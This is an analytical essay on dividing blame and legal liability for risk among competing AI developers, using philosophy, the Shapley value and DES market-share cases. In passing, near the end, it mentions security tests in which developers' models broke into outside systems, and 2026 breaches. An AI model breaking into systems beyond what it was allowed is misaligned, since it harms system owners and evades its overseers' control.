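Most people would want to distinguish a developer that created most of the danger from one that created a little of it. When five builders lift a plank, the stronger ones carry more of the weight, and it is natural to say that they contribute more. Bernstein states the corresponding moral principle that an agent's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much the agent contributed to causing it. But it is difficult to say what it means for one agent to contribute more than another.

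Bernstein imagines two assassins who shoot the same victim without knowing about each other. If the victim is ordinary and either bullet would have been enough, each assassin in a sense did all the killing. If the victim is so hardy that it took both bullets, each did only part of it, and so seems less responsible. But either assassin could have saved the hardy victim by not shooting, while neither could have saved the ordinary one. In that sense, each contributed more to the hardy victim's death. Bernstein finds no principled way to choose between these two ideas of contribution. On either idea, how responsible the assassins are depends partly on luck, because they didn't know which kind of victim they were shooting.

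The developers in Race 2 are like the assassins with the ordinary victim. Each contributed all of the danger if contributing means producing it, but none of it if contributing means making a difference to it. Measuring physical contributions doesn't help either. Bernstein imagines two soldiers who must both press a button to launch a weapon. One presses it and the other dances on it. The dancer transfers more energy but is no more responsible for the launch.

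Kaiserman would settle the puzzle by asking how far each act went towards being enough to cause the outcome. Each shot supplied only part of what it took to kill the hardy victim, so each assassin is only partly responsible for the death. But Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide. The first assassin would be just as responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. The first assassin is less responsible because the first shot was not enough alone, whether or not somebody else is to blame for the rest. Kaiserman separates responsibility for an outcome from blame, and allows that the assassin may deserve as much blame in both cases. Kaiserman also thinks liability should come in degrees, so that wrongdoers pay for a loss only to the extent that their wrongdoing contributed to it.

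In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio denies that one thing can be more of a cause than another. A dish of black beans and cilantro is mostly beans, but any other beans would have done, while no other herb would give the same taste as the cilantro. Sartorio thinks that nobody can say which ingredient contributes more, because the beans come closer to being enough for the dish and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. A race could contain both kinds of contributor. One developer might build huge systems that any of its rivals could have built, while a much smaller developer supplies the one method that they all need.

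Blame might still be proportionate to something other than degree of causation. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, suggest that it can depend on how much harm somebody caused. They discuss three people who each tip ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the water, the second's evaporates completely, and only a drop of the third's reaches the lake. The first person plainly caused more pollution than the others, whether or not anyone was "more of a cause" of it.

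That is useful for AI because risk, like pollution, comes in amounts. In Race 1, each developer's own systems carry a 10% risk, so it is fairly clear how much danger each one caused. But in Race 3, more than half of the 30% risk exists only because the developers affect one another. Anyone dividing that part among them has to choose a formula, and different formulas give different shares.

Even a perfect measure of added risk would not settle how much blame each developer deserves. Suppose developers A and B each add 5 points to the risk. A ran thorough tests that missed a flaw, whereas B found the same flaw and released its model anyway. B deserves far more blame. Demirtas disagrees with Sartorio about causation in *Causation comes in degrees* (2021), but argued in a 2022 paper that moral responsibility is not proportionate to causation. The apportionment view is more convincing as a way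 to work out how much danger a developer must answer for than as a measure of how badly it behaved.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

Dividing blame by the difference each developer made can also leave no developer with any, as in Race 2. Philosophers call it a responsibility void when a group is to blame but none of its members is.

Braham and van Hees close this void by holding an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent was a cause of it under the NESS test and had a reasonable alternative that would have made the agent less likely to be a cause. Each developer in Race 2 passes the NESS test and could have avoided being a cause by staying out of the race. So all three are responsible, even though none could have removed the danger alone.

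If every developer has a good excuse, there may be nobody to blame. Three developers might each test their own systems carefully and still create a danger because the systems interact in a way nobody could have foreseen at the time. Investigators should then look for earlier mistakes. If one developer had decided in March not to study such interactions because the work would delay a release, it could hardly plead ignorance in June. But if nobody made an earlier mistake, the danger may simply be bad luck.

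Pettit responds to such voids, as in the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, by blaming the organisation as well as its members. He worries that if only individuals can be responsible, people could organise themselves so that nobody has to answer for what they do together. But blaming the organisation works for a single company and not for A, B and C together, because they have no common procedure for making decisions.

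Some philosophers would blame such a group anyway. Collins and de Haan accept that an unorganised group can be to blame. Their example is a mob that traps people in a burning building by surrounding it, which no single person could do. Friedenberg and Halpern also assign blame to a group without requiring it to have a decision procedure. How much blame they assign depends on how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate. The fishermen would deserve little blame as a group for the loss of the fish if no two of them spoke the same language, but a lot if they could easily have installed sensors to monitor everyone's catch. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using a formula called the Shapley value.

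This is a sensible way to judge how bad a joint failure was. AI developers that could easily have agreed on limits failed worse than developers that had no way to trust one another. But nobody can ask an unorganised industry to explain itself or change its plans, so the blame has to fall on individual companies. Pettit's worry about incentives also applies. If nobody were to blame for the joint risk when developers had no common decision procedure, they would have a reason never to create one.

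### Judging the choice, the result and the repair separately

The three views conflict less if each is applied to a different question about a developer.

| What is being judged | What it depends on | Effect of more contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the developer's own risky choice | What it did, knew and could have done | None, unless they change the risk or the options it faced |
| Blame for the joint result | The danger it added, and the part of its rivals' carelessness that its own wrongdoing encouraged | May raise or lower it |
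| Share of the repair | How the law or an agreement divides a fixed loss | Usually lowers it |

Suppose developer A skips a safety test to release a model early, developer B skips the same test to keep up, and an accident follows that does $30 billion of damage. A's decision was equally reckless whether one rival copied it or five unexpectedly did, but it was worse if A could have foreseen that five would. A is also partly to blame for the tests its rivals skipped because of its decision, so it bears more blame if five rivals copied it than if one did. The $30 billion can be divided, however, so each company could pay less if six shared the bill than if two did.

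Several of the philosophers discussed here would object to part of this. Kutz would make people who share a project answerable for all of its results, however little danger each added. Kaiserman rejects the idea that one wrongdoer's payment should depend on how responsible the others are. Each would pay only for its own contribution, which protects small contributors but could leave victims without full compensation if a large contributor went bankrupt.

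Demirtas (2023) holds that moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to the agent, and so would reject any separate blame for the joint result. On that view, A is no more to blame if its rivals happen to copy it than if they don't. People who think a drunk driver who kills someone deserves more blame than one who gets home safely will disagree. The dispute matters less before a catastrophe than after one, because a developer that takes shortcuts expecting its rivals to copy them has already made a worse choice than one with good reason to think nobody will follow.

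## Calculating a developer's share of the risk

If a developer's blame for the joint result depends on the danger it added, a judge needs a way to measure that danger. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have proposed several formulas, which can give very different answers for the same race. The four invented races are useful for testing the formulas because, unlike any real race, they have exact figures.

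### The risk that would go if one developer left

The simplest measure is the last-in contribution, which is the total risk minus what the risk would be if only that developer were absent. In Race 1, where accidents are independent, it is 27.1% − 19%, or 8.1 percentage points for each developer. In Race 2, where any one developer is enough to create the danger, it is 20% − 20%, or zero. In Race 3, where the developers push one another to cut safety, it is 30% − 15%, or 15 points.

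This is the right figure for a developer that is deciding whether to leave while the others stay. It works less well as a share of the danger, because the developers' figures don't add up to the total:

| Race | Total risk | Last-in contribution of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate accidents | 27.1 | 8.1 | 24.3 |
| 2. One is enough | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Pressure | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The 2.8 points missing from Race 1 are the chance that two or more developers fail, in which case no single developer made the difference. In Race 2, all 20 points are missing for the same reason. In Race 3, the sum is too high because the danger that comes from A and B pressuring each other would disappear if either left, so it counts towards both figures.

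A judge could scale the figures so that they add up to the total, which would give 10 points each in Race 3. But scaling can't make three figures of zero add up to 20.

### How far a developer is from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure of responsibility that stays above zero even when an outcome has more causes than it needs. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own conduct decided the outcome. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility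 of 1.

In Race 2, A would become decisive if both B and C dropped out. So *k* is 2, and each developer gets 1/3.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* applies the formula to a real case with the same structure. During a siege in London, a drunk barrister aimed a shotgun at the police, and three marksmen each fired a shot that would have killed him. The formula gives each marksman a responsibility of 1/3 for the death, and gives the barrister 1 because nobody would have fired if he hadn't aimed the gun. The figures add up to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also measure only causal responsibility, so each marksman gets 1/3 even though an inquest found that all the shots were lawful.

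The formula can give large and small contributors the same score. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the only voter in a 1–0 election scores the same as a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses, and both people get the same score. They suggest giving more weight to bigger contributions, but that doesn't change the scores in the porch example. Neither load would have broken the porch alone, so each person was decisive and still gets 1. The weights would help if either load alone had been enough to break the porch, since the scores would then be 0.9 and 0.1.

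The formula also needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so to apply it to a risk, the judge has to choose a threshold, and that choice can change each developer's share. In Race 4, A is the careful developer and the total risk is 25%. If the outcome is "a risk of at least 5%", each developer could produce it alone, so each gets 1/3. If the outcome is "a risk of at least 20%", B and C each get 1 because the risk would drop to 18% if either left, while A gets 0.

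A judge also has to decide what counts as a separate contributor. If the judge treats B and C in Race 2 as a single contributor, "the rest of the industry", only one change is needed to make A decisive, and A's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) concedes that a situation doesn't necessarily have a "right" model.

### How people assign blame in groups

Psychologists have tested whether people's own judgements follow a formula like this. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, 69 people each joined a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, they had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. The experimenters assigned each person to one of three rules:

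- the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6
- the team lost if any one member was wrong by more than 2
- the team won only if at least one member was exactly right

The middle rule is like Race 2, since one careless player is enough to make the team lose. Suppose John is wrong by 4 and Toby by 3, and the other two players are close enough. If people match blame to the size of the error, John gets 4 and Toby gets 3. If they use the but-for test, both get 0, because the team would have lost even if either one had done well. Chockler and Halpern's formula, scaled to a maximum of 10, gives each 5.

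Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared these three predictions with the ratings. The median correlation was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. The formula best fitted the ratings of 52 of the 69 people, and matching best fitted those of the other 17. People still tended to give more blame for bigger errors, even when the size of the error made no difference to the result. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) therefore describes the match between the formula and people's judgements as qualitative.

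*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used teams whose members had different roles to show that people weren't just dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed. In one game, C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. If A failed, people blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had, although the number of failures was the same. The team still needed A if C succeeded, but not if B did.

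*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* describes a later experiment by the same three researchers, in which 40 people rated, before the game began, how critical a player was. A simple rule predicted these ratings with a correlation of 0.97. It gives a full score to a player the team can't win without, and divides the score equally among players when any one of them would be enough. The probability that the player would be decisive was a much worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.62.

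People then judged responsibility for the results, and Chockler and Halpern's formula sometimes failed to predict their judgments. When all four players on a team fail, the formula gives each a responsibility of 1 if one success would have been enough to win, because any player could have changed the result alone, and 1/4 if all four had to succeed. People did the opposite, and blamed a player more when everyone had to succeed. But when the player's role stayed the same, they gave more responsibility to a player who could have changed the result alone. They seemed to consider both how much the team had needed the player and whether the player could have changed what happened.

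Keeping the world safe in Race 2 is a task in which everyone has to succeed, because all three developers must hold back. These results therefore suggest that people would blame each developer quite heavily even if its rivals were sure to go ahead. But the players in the experiments were teammates in a harmless game, and people may judge rivals in a dangerous industry differently. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also didn't test the Shapley value, the main alternative to Chockler and Halpern's formula.

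### What the developer believed

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed when it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

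Suppose A enters Race 2 believing there is an even chance that B and C will both race too and an even chance that neither will. A's degree of responsibility for the danger will be 1/3 if they race and 1 if they don't, so its degree of blame is the average, 2/3.

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives the exact formula for the definition of blame from which Friedenberg and Halpern started. It compares what the agent did with each alternative:

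blame = (increase in the probability of the bad outcome) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The increase in risk counts as zero if the alternative would have been no safer, and the extra cost counts as zero if the alternative would have cost no more. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost lowers the score. The agent's final score is the highest that any alternative produces.

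A developer in Race 3 believes its rivals will stay. It could leave, which would cut the total risk from 30% to 15% but cost it $40 billion. It could also stay and test its systems properly, which would cut the risk to 24% and cost $5 billion. If *N* is $100 billion, leaving scores 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.09, and testing scores 0.06 × 0.95, or 0.057. The developer's blame is the higher score, 0.09. If *N* is $50 billion, leaving scores only 0.03 and testing scores 0.054, so the judge would blame the developer mainly for the tests it skipped. This is useful because a company that could not reasonably afford to leave a race may still have been able to afford better tests. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to costs is partly subjective, and here that weight changes both the amount of blame and the reason for it.

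The formula fails in Race 2 as it did for the fishermen on the lake. If A is certain that B and C will go ahead, its blame is zero, but if it thinks there is a 10% chance that both will drop out, taking part adds an expected 2 points of risk. A developer could therefore lower its score by judging its rivals more likely to go ahead.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly answer this by letting the judge use the beliefs that the agent should have had. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, the judge can use the probability of harm that the doctor would have estimated after reading them. Likewise, a judge can ask what a well-informed developer would have expected its rivals to do. But if that developer would have been certain that they would go ahead, the score is still zero.

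Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, rely even less on the agent's actual effects. They consider an AI system that grades essays and passes difficult ones to a person. If the AI wrongly grades an essay without asking for help, they hold it responsible even if the person would have made the same mistake, because they think an AI should always consider that a person might help. They also hold responsible whoever designed its system for asking. By the same reasoning, a developer that never asked its rivals whether they would slow down could be at fault even if they would have refused. However, for a particular mistake, this approach only identifies who is responsible and doesn't assign shares.

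### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the best-known formula for shares in 1953, as a way to divide what people gain by working together. Imagine that the developers join the race one at a time. Each adds some amount to the risk when it joins, and that amount may depend on who is already there. A developer's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order of joining. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is the total risk when only the developers in group *S* take part, and *n* is the number of developers, then developer *i*'s share is

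φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group *S* without *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of developers in the group. The part with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

In the first three races the developers are alike, so only a developer's place in the order matters:

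| Race | Adds if first | Adds if second | Adds if third | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate accidents | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 9.03 |
| 2. One is enough | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 3. Pressure | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Friedenberg and Halpern think any division of blame should meet three conditions. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total risk, as the three shares here always do. Symmetry means that an agent's share can't depend on its name. Strong monotonicity means that if an agent adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only formula that meets all three conditions. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, attribute much of the Shapley value's appeal to this kind of uniqueness.

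Race 4 needs the full calculation because A differs from B and C. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| B, A, C | −2 | 20 | 7 |
| B, C, A | −5 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | −2 | 7 | 20 |
| C, B, A | −5 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | −0.67 | 12.83 | 12.83 |

These three figures for A are all correct, but they measure different things. A would create 5 points of risk if it were the only developer. Its last-in contribution is −5, which means that A's presence lowers the risk by 5 points, given that B and C are racing. Its Shapley value, about −0.67, is an average over these two cases and the ones in between, including races that never took place. A judge who wants to know whether A should have left the race should use the last-in contribution. The Shapley value is more useful for comparing A's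 part in the whole danger with that of B or C.

### Counting what the developers could have prevented

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They calculate it from how much each group could have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, after allowing for the cost of coordinating.

One worked example is a seven-member committee that needs four votes to pass a good bill. Five members vote no, so the bill fails. One of the five had believed that each of the other six was 60% likely to vote yes, and that members could together press everyone to vote yes. Each member who joined in would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100 units. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. Given those beliefs and costs, the whole committee's blame is about 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote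 would have cost only 500, her blame would be 0.12. A member with the original beliefs and costs who voted yes would still have blame of 0.022, because she could have pressed the others.

In this method a group's blame never falls when it gains a member, since the larger group can do anything that the smaller one could. As a result, nobody's share can be negative. This matters in Race 4. Suppose the developers could coordinate at no cost, and measure each group by the largest cut in the 25% risk that it could achieve if some or all of its members left:

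- A alone could achieve nothing
- B or C could cut 7 points, with or without A's help
- B and C together could cut 20 points
- all three could cut the whole 25 points

The Shapley values are then 1.67 for A and 11.67 each for B and C. A gets a small positive share because the last 5 points of risk would disappear only if A stopped too. For a careful company, this seems a fairer measure of blame than −0.67 because it reflects both that A made the race safer and that A could have helped to end it. The shares in the other three races do not change.

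Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also start from what groups could have prevented. They call a group forward responsible if it could have guaranteed that the outcome wouldn't happen, whatever everyone else did, and no smaller part of it could have. In Race 2 that group is all three developers. Baier and colleagues don't think the share should depend on whose action took effect first. They hold two assassins equally responsible if both shoot someone at the same time without knowing about each other, even if one bullet arrives slightly earlier. The NESS test would count only the earlier shot as a cause of the death. A judge will probably prefer Baier and colleagues' approach for measuring wrongdoing and the NESS test for explaining how the danger arose.

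### Figures for races that never happened

Calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for the total risk with every possible group of developers. Three developers can form eight groups, including the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. Only one of those groups is the real industry. The others are hypothetical, so nobody can observe them. Even for the real industry, nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly.

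Small errors in estimating the total risk can change whether a careful developer appears to have added to it, so experts whose estimates differ by a few percentage points could disagree about that. If the total risk in Race 4 with all three developers were 32% instead of 25%, A's Shapley value would be about +1.67 instead of −0.67. The Shapley value changes sign at a total of 27%, and A's last-in contribution does so at 30%. At 28%, A's last-in contribution would therefore be −2, but its Shapley value would be about +0.33.

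A's share can also change sign even if nothing in the real race changes. Suppose the total risk is again 25%, but A would have created a risk of 10% rather than 5% if it had been the only developer. Its Shapley value is then +1 percentage point. The judgement now depends on how a company would have behaved without competitors, and there is very little evidence about that.

These values are easier to calculate if you can rerun the events. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with groups of AI agents in simulated economies, stock markets and social networks. When something extreme happened, such as a market crash, they replaced some of the agents' actions with safe ones that experts had chosen and ran the simulation again. Their tests with four agents and five time steps had 20 actions, and so more than a million combinations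 of actions to keep. A random sample of 1,000 of these combinations usually gave almost the same answer as the full calculation. The main difficulty with a real race is that the judge has no simulator that anyone should trust, rather than the amount of computing.

The work of Tang and colleagues also shows that the judge has to decide what to substitute for a developer's conduct. They replaced dangerous actions with safe ones and left the agents in the simulation, whereas the figures for the four races assume that a developer disappears. Suppose each developer in Race 1 could have cut its own risk from 10% to 4% by taking proper care. Three careful developers would have created a total risk of about 11.5%, so carelessness accounts for the other 15.6 percentage points. That is about 5.2 points for each developer, compared with 9.03 if the alternative is not to exist. For a judge who thinks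 building AI is acceptable but carelessness isn't, 5.2 is the better figure.

Another 2026 paper, *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* by Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, avoids counterfactuals by having firms agree their shares of the loss in advance. It studies a network in which one firm has to cancel a contract, which forces another firm to cancel one of its own, and so on down to the final customer. Gudmundsson and colleagues reject rules that depend on losses from cancellations that didn't happen, because those losses are hard to verify. Instead, each firm pays a fixed fraction of the total loss. They suggest basing the fractions on how many of the possible chains of cancellations include each firm, and prove that these fractions are the Shapley values of a related problem.

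Paying a share of the total loss gives each firm a reason to care about the whole chain of cancellations. If a firm pays only for the loss it directly causes, it may choose a cancellation that is cheap for itself but sets off many others. Similarly, a developer that answers only for its own accidents has no reason to worry about how its haste affects its rivals. But the firms in the model know the network and agree to the rule before anything goes wrong. AI developers haven't agreed on any such shares, and nobody reliably knows how they affect one another.

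### When companies merge or multiply

A developer's Shapley value can change with the number of developers, even if the danger and the developer's own conduct stay the same. With ten developers in Race 2, each would get 2 points, a tenth of what a lone developer would get for the same conduct. This is the shrinking-share view in a more mathematical form. The result follows from the efficiency condition, which assumes there is a fixed sum to divide.

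Mergers and splits also have odd effects. If A and B merge in Race 2, the new company gets 10 points, although A and B had more than 13 between them. C's share rises from 6.67 to 10 because of a deal it had no part in. If A instead splits into two independent companies, the four developers get 5 points each, so the two halves of A have 10 between them, while B and C each have less than before.

The other races are less sensitive to a merger on paper, in which both teams carry on as before. In Race 3 the merged company gets 20 points, the same as its two parts had, and in Race 1 its share hardly changes. In Race 4, a paper merger of B and C would move A's share from −0.67 to zero. A judge can reduce the problem by treating companies under common control as one developer, but would still need a reason for using common control as the test.

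For these reasons, the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a fixed sum, such as a bill for safety research. But a judge who used it in Race 2 should treat the 6.67 points as each developer's share of the danger, not as evidence that each behaved only a third as badly as a lone developer would have.

### Computing power and capability as stand-ins

Nobody can observe most of the figures these formulas need, so a judge may want to use something easier to measure, such as each developer's share of the industry's computing power. This could work fairly well if danger rises in proportion to computing power and the developers don't affect one another much. It fails in Race 2, where a developer with a tenth of the computing power can create the whole danger alone. It does even worse in Race 4, where A makes the race safer. If A had half of the computing power there, it would get 12.5 of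 the 25 points, about as much as the Shapley value of B or C.

A developer's lead in capability isn't a simple measure of its share of the risk either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if all developers know each other's capability and enmity is at its maximum, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance. A measure that gave the leader more of the blame as its lead grew would therefore blame it more when disaster was less likely. But a big lead may add to the danger in a race where followers copy the leader.

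It is probably better to look for separate evidence of each way a developer affects the risk, such as its own record of accidents and its rivals' internal documents. This evidence doesn't give an exact share, but a judge can use it to set low and high estimates for each figure and see which conclusions hold across the range.

In Race 4, A's Shapley value ranged from −0.67 to 1.67 depending on the assumptions, while B's and C's each stayed between 12 and about 15. From these estimates, a judge couldn't tell whether A had added to the danger, but could be confident that A's share was much smaller than either rival's.

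## How courts have split liability among many producers

Courts have had to choose among similar answers, though they were dividing damages rather than blame. When several companies act carelessly and someone falls ill, a judge can hold each company liable for the whole harm, make each pay a share, or award the victim nothing because nobody can prove which company caused the illness.

Joint and several liability is the oldest way to hold each wrongdoer responsible for the whole loss. The legal research service Casemine explains that a victim can collect full damages from any one wrongdoer, who may then seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. The choice between these rules matters most when one wrongdoer has no money. Suppose companies A, B and C cause a loss of $700,000, their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and B is bankrupt and can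 pay nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can still collect the full $700,000 from A or C. Under several liability, the victim can collect only $490,000, because A and C don't owe B's share.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $350,000 | 0 | $140,000 | $210,000 |
| Joint and several | $500,000 | 0 | $200,000 | 0 |

The second row assumes that A and C cover B's part in proportion to their own shares. The victim could instead collect all $700,000 from C, which would then have to seek $500,000 from A.

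Joint and several liability only partly resembles the view that each company bears the whole blame. Each company is liable for the victim's full damages, but the victim can collect them only once. If one wrongdoer is bankrupt or missing, the others must pay its share, so the loss doesn't fall on the victim. The rule doesn't imply that all the wrongdoers behaved equally badly.

### Two hunters and one pellet

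In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court considered an accident among three men hunting quail. A bird rose between Charles Summers and his two companions, who both shot at it from 75 yards away. They knew Summers was in their line of fire. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it must have come from one gun or the other.

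A claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the injury. Here the chance was only about 50% for each hunter, so the usual rule would have held neither liable, although one of them had caused the injury. The NESS test doesn't help either, because nobody knew whose shot had hit the claimant.

The court moved the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each owed the full amount, and the court left them to divide it between themselves. It thought it unfair to make Summers identify who shot him when both men had been negligent towards him and had together put him in that position. It also quoted a Mississippi decision about two men who had shot across a highway, in which the judges said that any other result would exonerate both.

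That is close to the main objection to the replacement defence in Race 2, where each of three developers can truthfully say that the danger would exist without it. But all three developers are causes of the danger, whereas one of the hunters may have injured nobody. He still had to pay because he had taken the same unreasonable risk as the other man and couldn't prove that he hadn't caused the injury.

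The rule applies only to people who have done something wrong. A third hunter who had kept his gun pointed at the ground would have had nothing to prove. Likewise, a court that followed *Summers* after an AI accident would first have to find that each developer had been careless.

### A drug with 200 makers

The rule for two hunters was harder to apply to 200 possible culprits. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that companies sold between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer ten or more years later. Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant bladder tumour, alleged that the makers had failed to test the drug and had ignored signs that it was dangerous and didn't work.

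Judith Sindell couldn't say which company had made the DES her mother took, because the makers all used the same formula and pharmacists handed out whatever brand they had. The trial court dismissed her case for that reason. The California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three, after rejecting three existing theories of liability, two of which matter a good deal for AI.

The *Summers* rule itself, which makes defendants prove they did not cause the harm, matters least. In *Summers*, both people who could have caused the injury were defendants, but the appeal in *Sindell* involved only five of about 200 makers. If each company was equally likely to have made the pills, there was a 2.5% chance that one of the five had, and the court thought that was too small a chance to fairly make them prove they hadn't.

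Sindell also argued that the companies had acted in concert. People who agree to do something wrong, even tacitly, are liable for what the others do, and so are people who knowingly give a wrongdoer substantial encouragement. Under this rule, courts had held drivers who raced each other on public roads liable even when only one of them hit somebody. Sindell's evidence of concert was that the makers had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court rejected the argument because companies in every industry do this, and if imitation were enough, almost any manufacturer would be liable for the defective products of all its competitors. By the same reasoning, imitation among AI developers would not be enough to show concert, even though an AI race may sound like a road race.

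AI developers are more like the drug makers than the drivers, because they mostly watch and respond to one another without agreeing. A claimant would probably need evidence of an understanding, such as messages between two companies arranging to drop the same test. The law here is narrower than Collins and de Haan's moral view, under which a developer can be partly to blame for carelessness it influenced, even without an agreement.

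The third theory came from *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal case about 13 children hurt by blasting caps in 12 separate explosions. The six defendants made up almost the whole American industry. All had left warnings off the individual caps and handed some of their safety work to a trade association. The judge held that such evidence could show they jointly controlled the risk. If the children could prove that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that the cap wasn't its own. The judge warned that a rule suited to five or ten producers might be unreasonable for an industry of countless small ones.

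The California court wouldn't extend this theory to 200 drug companies that had no such association, especially because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controlled how they tested and labelled their products. All of these reasons are weaker for AI. There are much closer to six leading developers than 200, and no American regulator controls their tests as closely as the FDA controlled testing for DES. Four of these developers also relied on the same contractor, Irregular, for the security tests in which their models broke into outside systems. A judge could reasonably conclude that companies that give one contractor a safety task share control of that part of the risk.

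But the theory in *Hall* is for cases where nobody knows who made the product, as with the caps. AI accidents have mostly not had that problem, and investigators could trace each of the 2026 breaches to a particular developer. A court would need the theory only if, for example, a swarm of AI agents did great damage and nobody could tell whose they were.

### Liability by market share

In *Sindell*, the court divided liability by each company's sales instead of by the number of companies. A claimant could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each would then pay a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90%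 of the drug. If so, there was only a 10% chance that suing them would miss the company that made her mother's pills.

The judges justified the change by arguing that negligent companies should bear the cost before an innocent victim does. They added that companies can insure themselves and spread the expense among their customers, and that the prospect of paying gives them a reason to make safer drugs. They also reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it caused. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company made 20% of the pills. It probably injured about 200 of the women, so it should owe about $200 million. Under the market-share rule, it pays $200,000 to each of the 1,000 women, which is also $200 million.

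Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay a woman even though it very probably had nothing to do with her illness. He was right about the individual case. The majority's answer works only if many women sue, so that what a company overpays in some cases offsets what it underpays in others.

The California Supreme Court refined the rule in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), holding that a maker with 10% of sales did not have a substantial share of the market on its own. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court limited each maker's liability to its own market share, so a woman who sued companies with 90% of the market could recover at most 90% of her loss.

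When the New York Court of Appeals decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), nearly 500 similar actions were pending in the state. About 300 makers had entered and left the market over 24 years, according to Casebriefs' *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly Co*. The court used each company's share of national sales to divide liability, mainly because nobody could reliably work out shares for a smaller area. It accepted that national shares wouldn't match the injuries each company had caused in New York. According to Legalfly's *Case Summary Hymowitz v Eli Lilly Co*, it therefore based liability on each company's overall culpability, measured by the risk it had created for the public.

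As a result, a company that could prove it hadn't made the mother's pills paid nothing in California, but still had to pay in New York if it had sold DES for use in pregnancy. The trade publication Pink Sheet quotes the New York court's view that facts such as a pill's distinctive look, or a company's selling only to certain pharmacies, "in no way diminish the culpability of a defendant for marketing the product".

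Two courts dealing with the same drug thus disagreed about whether luck should affect a company's liability. The New York rule is closer to judging companies by the risks they took, since a maker whose pills a particular family happened not to take had behaved no better than the rest. The rule is harder to defend as compensation, because it can make a company pay for an injury it can prove it didn't cause. Even in New York, companies paid only after someone had fallen ill.

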